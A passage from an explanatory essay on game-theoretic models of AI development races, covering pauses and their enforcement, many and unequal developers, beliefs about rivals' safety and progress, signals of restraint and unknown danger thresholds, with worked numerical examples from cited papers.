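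The threat to resume development can also lose credibility when a race is too dangerous. In the scenario behind the simulation, a race carries an 80 percent probability of catastrophe, and a 36-month joint pause reduces it to 2.3 percent. At these risks, a leader that discovered cheating at the start would rather keep waiting than restart. Safety research makes restarting a credible response after about six months, and the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. Sabotage is a better threat here because it stops the dangerous project instead of adding a second one.

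A harsher punishment would also extend the agreement in Gan's main example. If a cheat caught in time were left with 0 instead of 1, the required chance of discovery would fall from 32 to 22 percent, and a window of 4.4 months would be long enough. The agreement could then last until about month 30 if the other country were willing to inflict the damage, whereas Plan A's pause would last 60 months. To make a long pause hold, Gan suggests inspection standards that tighten over time or an earlier date for resuming development.

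## What changes with more developers and unequal ones

Most models of restraint and deterrence have two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this assumption for states on the grounds that only a few have the computing infrastructure and talent to build superintelligence. The assumption is harder to defend for companies, since Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all compete at or near the frontier. The competitors are also unequal, and a developer that expects to lose may choose differently from one that expects to win.

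### Trusting four rivals instead of one

The opening illustration extends to more developers. At a risk of 50 percent, well above the critical level of 20 percent, each developer gets 0.8 if everyone pauses. If even one developer races, those who paused get 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Racers have equal chances of winning, so if there are *k* of them, each gets 0.15 + 0.35/*k*. That is 0.5 for a lone racer, 0.325 for each of two and 0.22 for each of five.

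Let *q* be the probability that each rival independently pauses. With two developers, pausing is worth 0.15 + 0.65*q* and racing is worth 0.325 + 0.175*q*. Pausing is better when *q* exceeds 0.175/0.475, or about 0.37.

With five developers, all four rivals pause with probability *q*⁴, so pausing is worth 0.15 + 0.65*q*⁴. Racing is worth 0.15 plus 0.35 times the average of 1/*k*, which is (1 + *q* + *q*² + *q*³ + *q*⁴)/5. The two are equal when *q* is about 0.76.

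| Developers | Trust needed in each rival | Resulting chance that all rivals pause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 37% |
| 3 | 59% | 35% |
| 5 | 76% | 34% |
| 10 | 88% | 33% |

The critical risk level stays at 20 percent however many developers there are, because a lone racer still gets 1 − *p*. Each developer also still needs to believe there is about a one-in-three chance that nobody defects, but with more rivals, that requires much more trust in each one.

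The calculation assumes that rivals decide separately. If the other four would either all pause or all race, for instance because one rule binds them, a developer should pause when the chance that they pause is above 19 percent. This threshold is low because a developer loses little by pausing while the others race. Staying out is worth 0.15, compared with 0.22 for joining a five-way race.

### How a stop could spread

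Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Racing to Ruin*. They prove that two firms stop at the ceiling, and they argue in a footnote that the proof extends to any number of firms. Their reasoning is that each firm that stops knows the remaining ones will see it and stop in turn, until all have stopped.

The two results differ because the firms have different information. In the calculation above, developers choose without knowing what the others are doing, so each has to guess about all of them at once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms observe every stop immediately and know that the others are rational. If the five developers in the illustration chose in turn under those conditions, all five would pause.

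The number of developers matters again when a rival might not follow a pause. Suppose the developers move in turn, each later one continues an unbroken pause with probability *q*, and everyone races once anyone has. The first developer should pause if *q* is above 27 percent when there are two developers, and above 57 percent when there are five. Developers need less trust in each other when they can see each other's choices, but the trust required still rises with the number of developers.

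### The first model with many teams

The many-developer race goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report that became a journal article in 2016. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between zero and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between zero and one. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first. Its AI is safe with probability *s*, in which case the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Otherwise a disaster leaves everyone with 0, so losing is as bad as disaster when *e* = 1.

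No team can pause in this model, so the risk depends on how many precautions the winner skips. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. Skipping a small precaution raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The added danger counts against the team only if it would have won anyway, which is less likely with more rivals. Each team therefore skips more precautions as the number of teams grows.

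The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2, so capability can count for up to twice as much as skipping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Disaster with two teams | Disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing capabilities makes the race more dangerous in this model, and later models have re-examined this finding. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second team. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, but it gets (1 − *e*)*s* if it loses. It therefore stays out of a sprint as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. The leader chooses exactly that level, so it takes great risks when its lead is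 narrow.

More teams can also make a race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge, since splitting them up would help only in unusual conditions.

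Their other remedy is to reduce enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by every team to donate part of the prize to good causes. Suppose five teams with the values in the table know everyone's capability and pledge half the prize. Suppose also that they consider the prize going to good causes 40 percent as bad as disaster. By the paper's formulas, the pledge lowers the probability of disaster from 67 to 52 percent and raises each team's expected payoff from 0.07 to 0.19. The pledge would take effect only once every team had signed, so no team would lose by signing early. As with Tan's version of the clause, the winner could still break its promise.

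### When a market has too many firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources stay fixed but are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives increases.

They also find a critical market size beyond which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms still race. Suppose, for example, that a safe win is worth 1, catastrophe is worth −1, and the winner's risk of catastrophe is 30 percent with two firms and 60 percent with five. Winning is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 with two firms and 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 with five. But a firm that leaves the five-firm race would still face the 60 percent risk. If losing to a safe winner is worth 0.3, leaving is worth 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6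 = −0.48, so the firm would rather stay and try to win.

The cancellation in Tan's model works the same way, since the firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part. Dziuda gives this explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and her co-author, Bueno de Mesquita, teach. He adds that it could explain why companies that spend billions on AI ask for regulation, since a common rule would relieve them of the pressure to give up safety.

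In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger depends on the market. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety where there are few firms, because each can then spend more on both safety and capability. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated market. The researchers suggest combining fewer competitors with more support for each. They also see merit in a publicly funded project that puts safety first, which would add a developer but encourage the private ones to be more careful.

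Consolidation has costs that a model of catastrophe leaves out. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that critics of government intervention warn it could mainly protect the profits of established firms. The evidence for consolidation also depends on an assumption, made by both Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues, that firms choose once and cannot react to one another.

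In Gan's model of competing labs, the number of labs has a similar effect. Each of *N* equal labs bears only one *N*th of the hazard that its speed adds, but gets the full improvement in its odds of winning. Each lab therefore races harder as the number of labs grows, provided that the industry's total hazard at a given research share does not depend on that number. If every new lab adds its own hazard, each may devote less to research, although the total risk still rises in his calculations.

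A common rule achieves far more than restraint by one lab, which the other labs only partly match. In Gan's scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists. A rule setting the research share that is best for the three labs together would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

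### A frontrunner and a laggard

In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, the frontrunner is the state with the better chance of reaching superintelligence first, and the laggard is its rival. Each state's chance depends on the capability gap and on technological uncertainty, σ. Greater uncertainty makes a given gap matter less. If its rival pauses, a state that races multiplies its odds of getting there first by e^*B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ and *s* is the probability that a racing winner's system is safe.

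A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if it considers catastrophe at least this many times as bad as a safe win is good:

*W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*L*/(1 − *s*) − 1

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes everything, and *L* is the state's chance of losing when both sides follow the same policy. Against a racing rival, the threshold is *sW*(e^*B* − 1)*L*/(1 − *s*) − 1. If *s* = 0.85, σ = 0.1 and *W* = 1, then *B* = 1.5 and the thresholds are as follows.

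| State | Chance of winning under equal policies | Threshold if the rival pauses | Threshold if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner | 88% | Pauses at any cost | 1.4 |
| Equal | 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Laggard | 12% | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The frontrunner pauses however harmful a catastrophe would be, because racing adds little to its chance of winning. If it raced against a pausing laggard, that chance would rise from 88 to about 97 percent, but 15 percent of those wins would end in catastrophe. Its chance of a safe win would therefore fall to about 82 percent. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing, so it would pause only if a catastrophe would be very harmful.

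Inequality can thus prevent a joint pause or secure one, depending on how bad catastrophe is relative to how good winning is. If catastrophe is two or three times as bad as winning is good, equal states could hold a joint pause, but in an unequal pair the frontrunner would pause and the laggard would race, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call subversion. If catastrophe is five times as bad, equal states are in a stag hunt and might race out of mistrust. In an unequal pair, both pause without needing to trust each other, because the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does and the laggard's best response is to pause too.

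The laggard becomes easier to persuade if winning matters less or the technology is less predictable. Its threshold falls from 3.6 to 2.2 if the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, and to 1.6 if σ doubles to 0.2 while the capability gap stays the same. Roussel and colleagues leave races with more than two states to future work, but they expect additional states to make a moratorium harder to sustain, as Armstrong and colleagues' findings suggest.

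Their frontrunner's confidence depends on the model's assumption that a pausing state can still win. In the opening illustration, a developer that pauses alone is certain to lose, and the roles reverse. If two developers have the same 88 and 12 percent chances of winning a joint race, again at a risk of 50 percent, the frontrunner should pause only if it thinks the laggard will pause with a probability above 51 percent. The laggard needs only a 12 percent probability that the frontrunner will pause, because it gives up little by staying out of a race it would probably lose.

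### Pausing from behind

A laggard in that position may do best to pause first, where the frontrunner can see it. If both keep racing, the laggard's expected value is 0.192. If the laggard pauses, it gets 0.15 if the frontrunner keeps racing and 0.8 if the frontrunner pauses too. Pausing is therefore better when the chance that the frontrunner follows is above about 6 percent. For a laggard with no chance of winning, pausing is better if there is any chance that the frontrunner follows.

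The argument requires that the laggard cannot catch up at current speeds and does not expect the frontrunner to slow down enough to be overtaken. The laggard must also prefer a safe defeat to catastrophe. Finally, finishing second must be worth no more than dropping out, since a state that could profit from building superintelligence slightly later would have a reason to keep going.

The frontrunner has to be able to see whether the laggard starts again and to restart in time. If it can, a pause delays its victory without endangering it. The critical level in the opening illustration assumes that a joint pause gives up much of the prize, so a frontrunner that loses only a few months might accept a pause even at a risk below that level. Gan's analysis of Plan A casts doubt on how long this would last, since a paused leader's safety margin shrinks.

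When several teams trail the leader, the effect of a pause depends on which team pauses. Suppose three teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have publicly known capabilities of 2, 1.8 and 1.6, and the enmity is 0.5. The leader is ahead by 0.2, so its safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 60 percent. If the second team withdraws, the lead grows to 0.4 and the probability falls to 20 percent. The team that withdrew also benefits, because its expected payoff from a safe defeat doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. If the third team withdraws instead, the lead stays at 0.2 and the probability of disaster stays at 60 percent.

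In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower races while the leader waits. Only the frontier creates danger in their model, so the follower can catch up without adding to it. A pause by the follower is valuable when being chased makes the leader hurry, or when the follower's own research can cause accidents.

### Knowledge in return for restraint

A laggard with a reasonable chance of winning will want something in return for giving up that chance. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the leader offer knowledge in exchange. They take the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear technology.

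In their model, two states decide in each period whether to do AI research. Research costs money, may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery brings immediate benefits and may produce transformative AI, which ends the race. Under the proposed deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one that it has already tested, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently.

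Under the deal, the leader is certain to win and the laggard gets technology it didn't have to develop. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is doing research. Whether they accept the deal depends on how far apart they are. If ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a laggard far enough behind gives up even without a deal. If they bring more, the laggard would do research however far behind it was, and the deal may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

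In one example, winning is worth 1 in every later period and losing is worth −4. A laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it might well win. When the gap is two discoveries, both sides accept the deal. When it is three or more, the leader refuses because it will probably win anyway and would rather keep its knowledge to itself.

Money would not work as well as shared knowledge. A laggard that received a single large payment could take it and continue racing. Regular payments would stop once the leader was too far ahead for the laggard to threaten it, and a laggard that foresaw this would not agree to the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal. Stafford and Trager find that such deals can survive even when neither side can observe the other perfectly.

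The nuclear precedent offers some support for the deal. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, though Stafford and Trager acknowledge that protection by nuclear-armed allies also contributed to this restraint. In their model, however, accidents are repeated losses that both states survive. The deal does not slow the leader, so it would do little to prevent a catastrophe that the leader's own system might cause.

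In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace they would choose together. None could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all the others' systems too, so each would bear the full hazard that its research added. Real labs publish late and keep some research private. Their findings would also reach foreign rivals, which might publish nothing in return.

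## How beliefs about a rival's safety and progress change the decision to pause

A developer deciding whether to pause has to judge its rival as well as its own system. Most of the calculations so far assume that every racer has the same probability of catastrophe and that everyone knows it. In practice, a developer may think its rival is more reckless, and may not know how close the rival is to winning or what it would do if it won.

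### A rival with its own probability of catastrophe

In the opening game, a safe win is worth 1, a joint pause 0.8, a safe defeat *v* = 0.3 and catastrophe 0. Let *p* be the probability that the developer causes catastrophe if it wins, and let *q* now be the same probability for its rival. Suppose the rival will race whatever the developer does. If the developer pauses, the rival wins and the developer's expected value is (1 − *q*)*v*. If the developer races, it wins half the time, with an expected value of 1 − *p*, and loses half the time, with an expected value of (1 − *q*)*v*.

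Pausing is therefore better when (1 − *q*)*v* exceeds 1 − *p*. The odds of winning don't affect this choice, because racing only replaces some of the rival's wins with the developer's own. With *p* = 0.8, the developer's own win is worth 0.2, so it should pause if *q* is below one third.

A developer yields in this way only when its own risk is very high. Even if its rival were perfectly safe, it would yield only if its own risk were above 70 percent. If the rival's risk were 50 percent, its own would have to exceed 85 percent, and it would never yield to a rival as dangerous as itself. These thresholds depend heavily on how much a developer values a safe defeat. If a safe defeat were worth 0.6, a developer would yield to a perfectly safe rival at a risk of 40 percent.

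The critical risk level is still 20 percent however careless the rival is, because it applies when the rival pauses too, and a paused rival causes no catastrophe. But a developer that isn't sure its rival will pause has to consider the risk from a rival that continues. If its own risk is 40 percent, the developer should pause when it thinks the chance of its rival pausing is above 43 percent if the rival would be perfectly safe, or above 59 percent if the rival's risk is 90 percent. A reputation for carelessness thus makes a joint pause harder to reach, even if both sides would prefer one.

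When the racers differ in safety, the decision also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, which cancels out when they are equally dangerous. If the developer values catastrophe at −*C*, it should yield to a racing rival when *C*(*p* − *q*) exceeds (1 − *p*) − *v*(1 − *q*). With a risk of 30 percent against a rival's 10 percent, it should yield once catastrophe is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival is more dangerous, a worse catastrophe is a stronger reason to race, which is Tan's saviour premium. Tan observes that those who speed up justify it by believing they are better at safety, which two rivals can both believe although at most one of them is right.

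The belief is just as important in the model of Roussel and colleagues, where a pausing state can still win and every racing state has a 15 percent risk. In their winner-takes-all case with two equal states and little technological uncertainty, pausing raises a racing rival's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. When the rival's risk is 15 percent, a state pauses once catastrophe is 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. If only the rival's risk changes, this threshold falls to about 4.1 times at 5 percent and rises to 21 times at 20 percent. Above about 24 percent, pausing makes catastrophe more likely overall, so the state races however bad catastrophe would be.

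### An incident at the rival

A developer can't observe its rival's probability of catastrophe, *q*, but it can learn about it from the rival's accidents. Suppose the developer believes there is a 90 percent chance that the rival is careful, with *q* = 0.1, and a 10 percent chance that the rival is careless, with *q* = 0.9. The expected value of *q* is then 0.18. If the developer's own probability of catastrophe is 0.8, it pauses.

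Then the rival has an incident. A careless developer has a 50 percent chance of such an incident, and a careful one has a 10 percent chance. Out of 1,000 rivals like this one, 900 would be careful, and 90 of them would have an incident. The other 100 would be careless, and 50 of them would have one. The chance that a rival with an incident is careless is therefore 50 out of 140, or about 36 percent. The expected value of *q* rises to about 0.39, which is above one third, so the developer now races.

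But the incident may also be evidence about the developer's own system. If both companies train their models in similar ways, the developer might raise its estimate of its own risk to 90 percent, and it would then go back to pausing.

| | Own risk | Rival's expected risk | Payoff from pausing | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 80% | 18% | 0.246 | 0.223 |
| After it, if it concerns only the rival | 80% | 39% | 0.184 | 0.192 |
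| After it, if it also concerns the developer | 90% | 39% | 0.184 | 0.142 |

The same incident can thus start a race or prevent one, depending on whether it reveals a fault in the rival's system or in technology that both developers use. In this example, a small doubt about its own system is enough to make the developer pause again, because its estimate of its own risk has to rise only to about 82 percent. If a shared fault would put that risk at 90 percent, a 16 percent chance of one is enough. A shared fault would probably make the rival more dangerous too, but a developer whose own risk is 90 percent keeps pausing until the rival's risk reaches two thirds.

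The same pattern appears with less extreme risks. If catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good, a developer with a 30 percent risk also pauses before the incident and races after it. It would pause again only if its own risk rose to about 46 percent, so a slight doubt about its own system would not be enough.

An investigation into the cause of an accident could therefore affect the race as much as the accident itself. Rivals would have more reason to race against a company if investigators traced the accident to poor supervision there. If they traced it to a training method that everyone uses, each developer would have more reason to hold back, and a developer whose rival had already paused would have no reason not to pause too.

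Periods without incidents are also evidence. In the example, one quiet period after the accident lowers the expected value of *q* from 0.39 to 0.29, and the developer pauses again. This assumes that the developer hears about every incident. If careful developers disclosed all of their incidents and careless ones disclosed only one in five, a report would be equally likely to come from either kind and would not help rivals tell them apart. If careless developers disclosed even fewer, an admitted accident would be a sign of care, so voluntary reporting could mislead rivals about who is dangerous.

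### Knowing how far a rival has got

Beliefs about a rival's progress affected the first nuclear race. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) use this example to introduce a model of what happens when states know more or less about each other's capability.

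The model builds on Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team's safety level is the chance that its AI is safe if it wins. Here, two states with an enmity of η each have a capability between zero and μ. A state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety level.

In the older model, the state with the better performance always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. A state with performance *k* beats a rival with performance *k*′ with probability e^(*mk*)/(e^(*mk*) + e^(*mk*′)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is zero, each state wins half the time. When *m* is 6, a state ahead by 0.1 in performance wins 65 percent of the time, and one ahead by 0.5 wins 95 percent.

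Disclosure has two opposite effects, which are easiest to see when the better performer always wins. The table uses the formulas for that case, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9 as in the paper's main example.

| Capabilities of the two states | Disaster if states know neither capability | Disaster if each knows only its own | Disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 20% | 58% | 89% |
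| 1.2 and 0.2 | 20% | 37% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 20% | 49% | 49% |

States that discover they are close in capability cut their precautions to get ahead. If they discover that they are far apart, the weaker one has little to gain by taking risks, and the stronger one can take precautions without losing its lead. When each state knows only its own capability, a strong state still gives up some safety in case its rival is strong too, and a weak state gives up more.

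States are safest when none of them knows any state's capability, including its own. A state that doesn't know whether it is weak can't respond to weakness by cutting corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that this case is always at least as safe as the one in which each state knows only its own capability, although they consider this ignorance unrealistic.

The two effects of disclosure nearly cancel out when the better performer always wins, but not when luck plays a part. In the paper's example, disclosing both capabilities lowers the risk if decisiveness (*m*) is below 6 and raises it above that. Two states that know they are equally capable each choose a safety level of 2/(*m*η), up to the maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, they cause a disaster 78 percent of the time when *m* is 10 and 56 percent of the time when it is 5. When *m* is below about 2.2, they take every precaution.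 They have less reason to cut corners when luck matters more, because a small advantage no longer decides the race. States that know only their own capability respond less to a change in luck, since the winner usually has a clearer advantage and a little more luck changes its chances less.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states should share information about capability early in a race, when progress is unpredictable, and that secrecy is safer near the end. They warn that hype can be dangerous, because states that expect rapid and certain progress have more reason to cut corners. The development of the atomic bomb fits this account. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. By 1942, the American government could forecast how long the work would take, and it greatly increased spending. In 1945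 it went ahead with the first test, although some of the project's physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

The paper's other historical cases are less convincing. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it knew that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four, but it still expanded its force to more than 1,000 by 1965. Under the model, we would expect the leader to race less once it knew how far ahead it was. The number of missiles is also a poor measure of how carefully a state develops a technology.

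The space race and the South African nuclear programme fit the argument better. The United States learned from the launch of Sputnik in 1957 that its rival was slightly ahead, and hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. The four cases illustrate the argument, but they can't test it because they were hand-picked.

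### Why secrecy can be safer in one model and worse in another

In these models, whether rivals should see each other's progress depends on what they can do with the information. The advice to keep capabilities secret late in a race comes from the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where each state chooses its precautions once and cannot pause. A state that learns its rival is close can use that only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* needs progress to be visible because a firm can react when its rival speeds up, and expecting that reaction discourages the rival from doing so.

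But companies do not reveal everything they have built. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a deployment lag, during which a new capability stays inside the company, earns no profits, creates no danger and remains invisible to the rival. A longer lag gives a firm more reason to break away from a shared pace, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that information could help in a repeated game where agreements are possible, but leave that case for later work. Their advice therefore applies best to rivals that have no agreement and no way to respond in time.

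An extension of their model also shows how one state's carelessness makes the other less careful. In the basic version, only the winner's precautions affect the probability of disaster. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, each state's own caution protects it less, so it takes fewer precautions. If states know neither their own capability nor their rival's, and the better performer always wins, the probability of disaster rises from 20 to 56 percent when the two states' precautions count equally.

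In a related result, states that mind disaster less than their rivals take fewer precautions, and a more cautious rival responds by taking fewer itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may mind disaster less, because democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. That is weak evidence about how either would handle AI, but the cautious side's response doesn't depend on which kind of government it faces.

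### Showing that a lead will not be abused

A state may also fear a careful rival that is winning. If it expects the winner to destroy its independence, it may attack before the race is over, which is the danger behind mutual assured AI malfunction. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince other countries that it would not destroy their independence even if it could. Restraint here means not using overwhelming power against others, so a country could show it while still developing AI at full speed.

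In this game, state A is on course for a decisive advantage and is either restrained or aggressive, but only A knows which. A can first send a costly signal. State B then either starts a preventive war or lets A gain the advantage and choose whether to exploit it. Peace gives both sides a payoff of zero, and war lowers each side's payoff by *c*. Exploitation adds *V* to an aggressive A's payoff and nothing to a restrained A's, and it lowers B's payoff by more than war would. As an illustration, *c* could be 2 and *V* could be 5.

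| Kind of cost | When A pays it | Example | Cost needed to reassure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | At least 5 |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | No amount works |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad | No amount works |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Assets deposited with a third party | At least 5 |

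The examples of troops and bases come from research on how states show willingness to fight. A sunk cost can work there, but it fails as a sign of restraint because an aggressive state would accept a larger one. A restrained A would accept a sunk cost of up to 2 to avoid a war. An aggressive A would accept up to 7, since it would avoid the war and also gain 5 from exploiting its advantage. Any sunk cost too large for the aggressive state would therefore also be too large for the restrained one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

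Tied hands and reducible costs work by changing what A will want to do later. If the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 5, even an aggressive A gains nothing by breaking it. Both kinds of state make the promise and keep it, so B never learns which kind it faces and does not need to. Patell and Guest find that a tied-hands pledge can separate the two kinds only if an aggressive state is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight at once. In the example, the penalty would have to be at least 7, and an aggressive state would have to find leaving its advantage unused at least as bad as war.

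The main difficulty is making the penalty large enough. Voters may not punish a government for breaking a promise to an enemy, and a state that dominates the world may not care what other states think. A deposit doesn't depend on public opinion, but a sum that is large today may seem trivial to a country that powerful AI has made much richer. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many of America's AI chips in a country it doesn't control. American developers could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. An aggressive state might still try to take its chips back by force.

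A government's intentions can also change. Patell and Guest calculate that B will attack if the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive exceeds *c* divided by B's loss from exploitation, which is 20 percent if that loss is 10. But this threshold applies only when the penalty is too small to restrain a newly aggressive A. In the example, a penalty of 5 or more would restrain an aggressive government, whether it had always been aggressive or had just become so.

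Reassurance doesn't have to be complete to prevent a war, because other countries may already doubt that the United States will get a decisive advantage. Suppose B sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, an 80 percent chance that the United States will get one if so, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would use it against B. The chance of exploitation is then 24 percent, and B attacks. If reassurance lowers the last estimate to 45 percent, the chance of exploitation falls to 18 percent, which is low enough to prevent the war. Weaker measures, such as giving Congress more control over first strikes or appointing officials known for valuing other countries' sovereignty, might achieve a change of that size.

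### When a developer misjudges its own safety

Costly signals could reveal a developer's intentions because the developer knows them, but it may not know how safe its own system is. In the opening game, a developer that knew it had a 90 percent risk would prefer to pause alongside a pausing rival, since racing would bring it 0.1 instead of 0.8. A careless developer with these payoffs that races against a paused rival must therefore think it is careful. It would make every pledge and pay every deposit that a careful developer would, so its rival couldn't use these signals to tell them apart. Outside tests of its systems might reveal the difference.

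None of these models lets a developer learn how dangerous its rival is. Tan allows the two sides to differ in safety but fixes the difference in advance. The states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model are unsure about capability but can work out each other's precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier manuscript that the states also know exactly how much those precautions achieve. They expect cautious states would invest less in safety research if they were unsure that it worked. Patell and Guest study uncertainty about intent, and the firms in *Racing to Ruin* are unsure whether their rival is the type that never stops. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about how bad a catastrophe would be to future work, but conjecture that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium easier to sustain.

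A model of learning from incidents would need to specify how closely developers' risks are correlated. If two developers share methods, one may learn more about its own risk from its rival's accident than from its own record.

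## What happens when nobody knows where the danger begins

Developers in most of these models know how dangerous each step is, but they need not know where disaster would strike. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh note that the hazard works as if disaster struck when the technology crossed some unknown level, referred to below as the danger point.

### A hazard as a hidden danger point

Suppose the danger point is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10 on a scale of capability. A developer that has reached 5 without disaster knows that the point lies in the next five units, so the hazard at 5 is 0.2 per unit. At any level *x* the hazard is 1/(10 − *x*), which rises with *x* because the range that could still contain the danger point shrinks.

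Under the stopping rule, a developer continues as long as its proportional gain exceeds the hazard. A lone developer with a gain of 0.2 per unit stops at 5, after running a 50 percent risk. If pressure from a rival raises the gain to 0.4, the developer stops at 7.5, after running a 75 percent risk.

If both developers had known the danger point, they would have stopped just short of it. They would have survived when the point was low and gone further when it was high. If the lone developer's profit starts at 1, it reaches 2.7 at level 5, but with an even chance of surviving, the expected profit is 1.36. If the developer knew the danger point and stopped just short of it, its profit would average 3.2.

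Two rivals gain even more from knowing where the danger begins. Suppose that half of the 0.4 profit per unit comes at the other's expense, so that each rival's profits grow by only 0.2 per unit when both advance. Stopping together at 7.5 is then worth 1.12 to each, compared with 3.2 if they knew where the danger begins.

The hazard can also be constant, in which case the danger point has an exponential distribution and surviving so far doesn't change the risk of the next step. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard never falls as the frontier advances, which rules out beliefs under which survival lowers the estimated risk. Suppose a developer with a gain of 0.2 thinks the hazard is the same at every level and equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.05. The average is 0.225, so under the rule it should stop at once. If it continued for about 0.8 units and survived, the average would drop below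 0.2 because the lower hazard would now be more likely, and it would keep falling with further survival. Unless it discounts the future very heavily, this developer does better never to stop, even though catastrophe is then certain eventually.

### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

Climate researchers have tested how people behave when a shared threshold is hard to locate. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) start from the usual view that climate talks are a prisoner's dilemma. In experiments of this kind, each member of a group can spend part of a personal fund on imaginary emission cuts. If the group's total spending falls short of a threshold, everyone suffers a large loss.

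Barrett and Dannenberg found that collective action to avoid the threshold was "virtually assured" when players knew where it was. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but uncertainty about the threshold's location caused cooperation to fail. Groups contributed roughly what they had proposed and pledged when the threshold was known, but when it was unknown they pledged less than they had proposed and contributed even less.

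This is because a known threshold makes the last contribution decisive. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives the example of a large emitter, which has reason to cut emissions if it is confident that enough others will, because its own cuts then prevent the catastrophe.

In an example with invented numbers, five countries must together make 50 units of cuts. Each unit costs 1, and every country loses 40 if they miss the target. If the other four have made 40 units of cuts, the fifth will pay 10 to avoid losing 40, because cutting one unit less would save it only 1. The countries are therefore in a coordination game. All five contributing is an equilibrium, but so is nobody contributing, because no country would pay 50 alone to avoid losing 40.

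If the target is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, one more unit of cuts lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. That is worth 2 to the five countries together but only 0.4 to the country making the cut, which gives up 1. No country contributes, and each loses 40, although cuts of 20 each would have made them all safe. The game is again a prisoner's dilemma. Uncertainty about the size of the loss would not have this effect, because the last unit needed to reach the target would still avert the full average loss.

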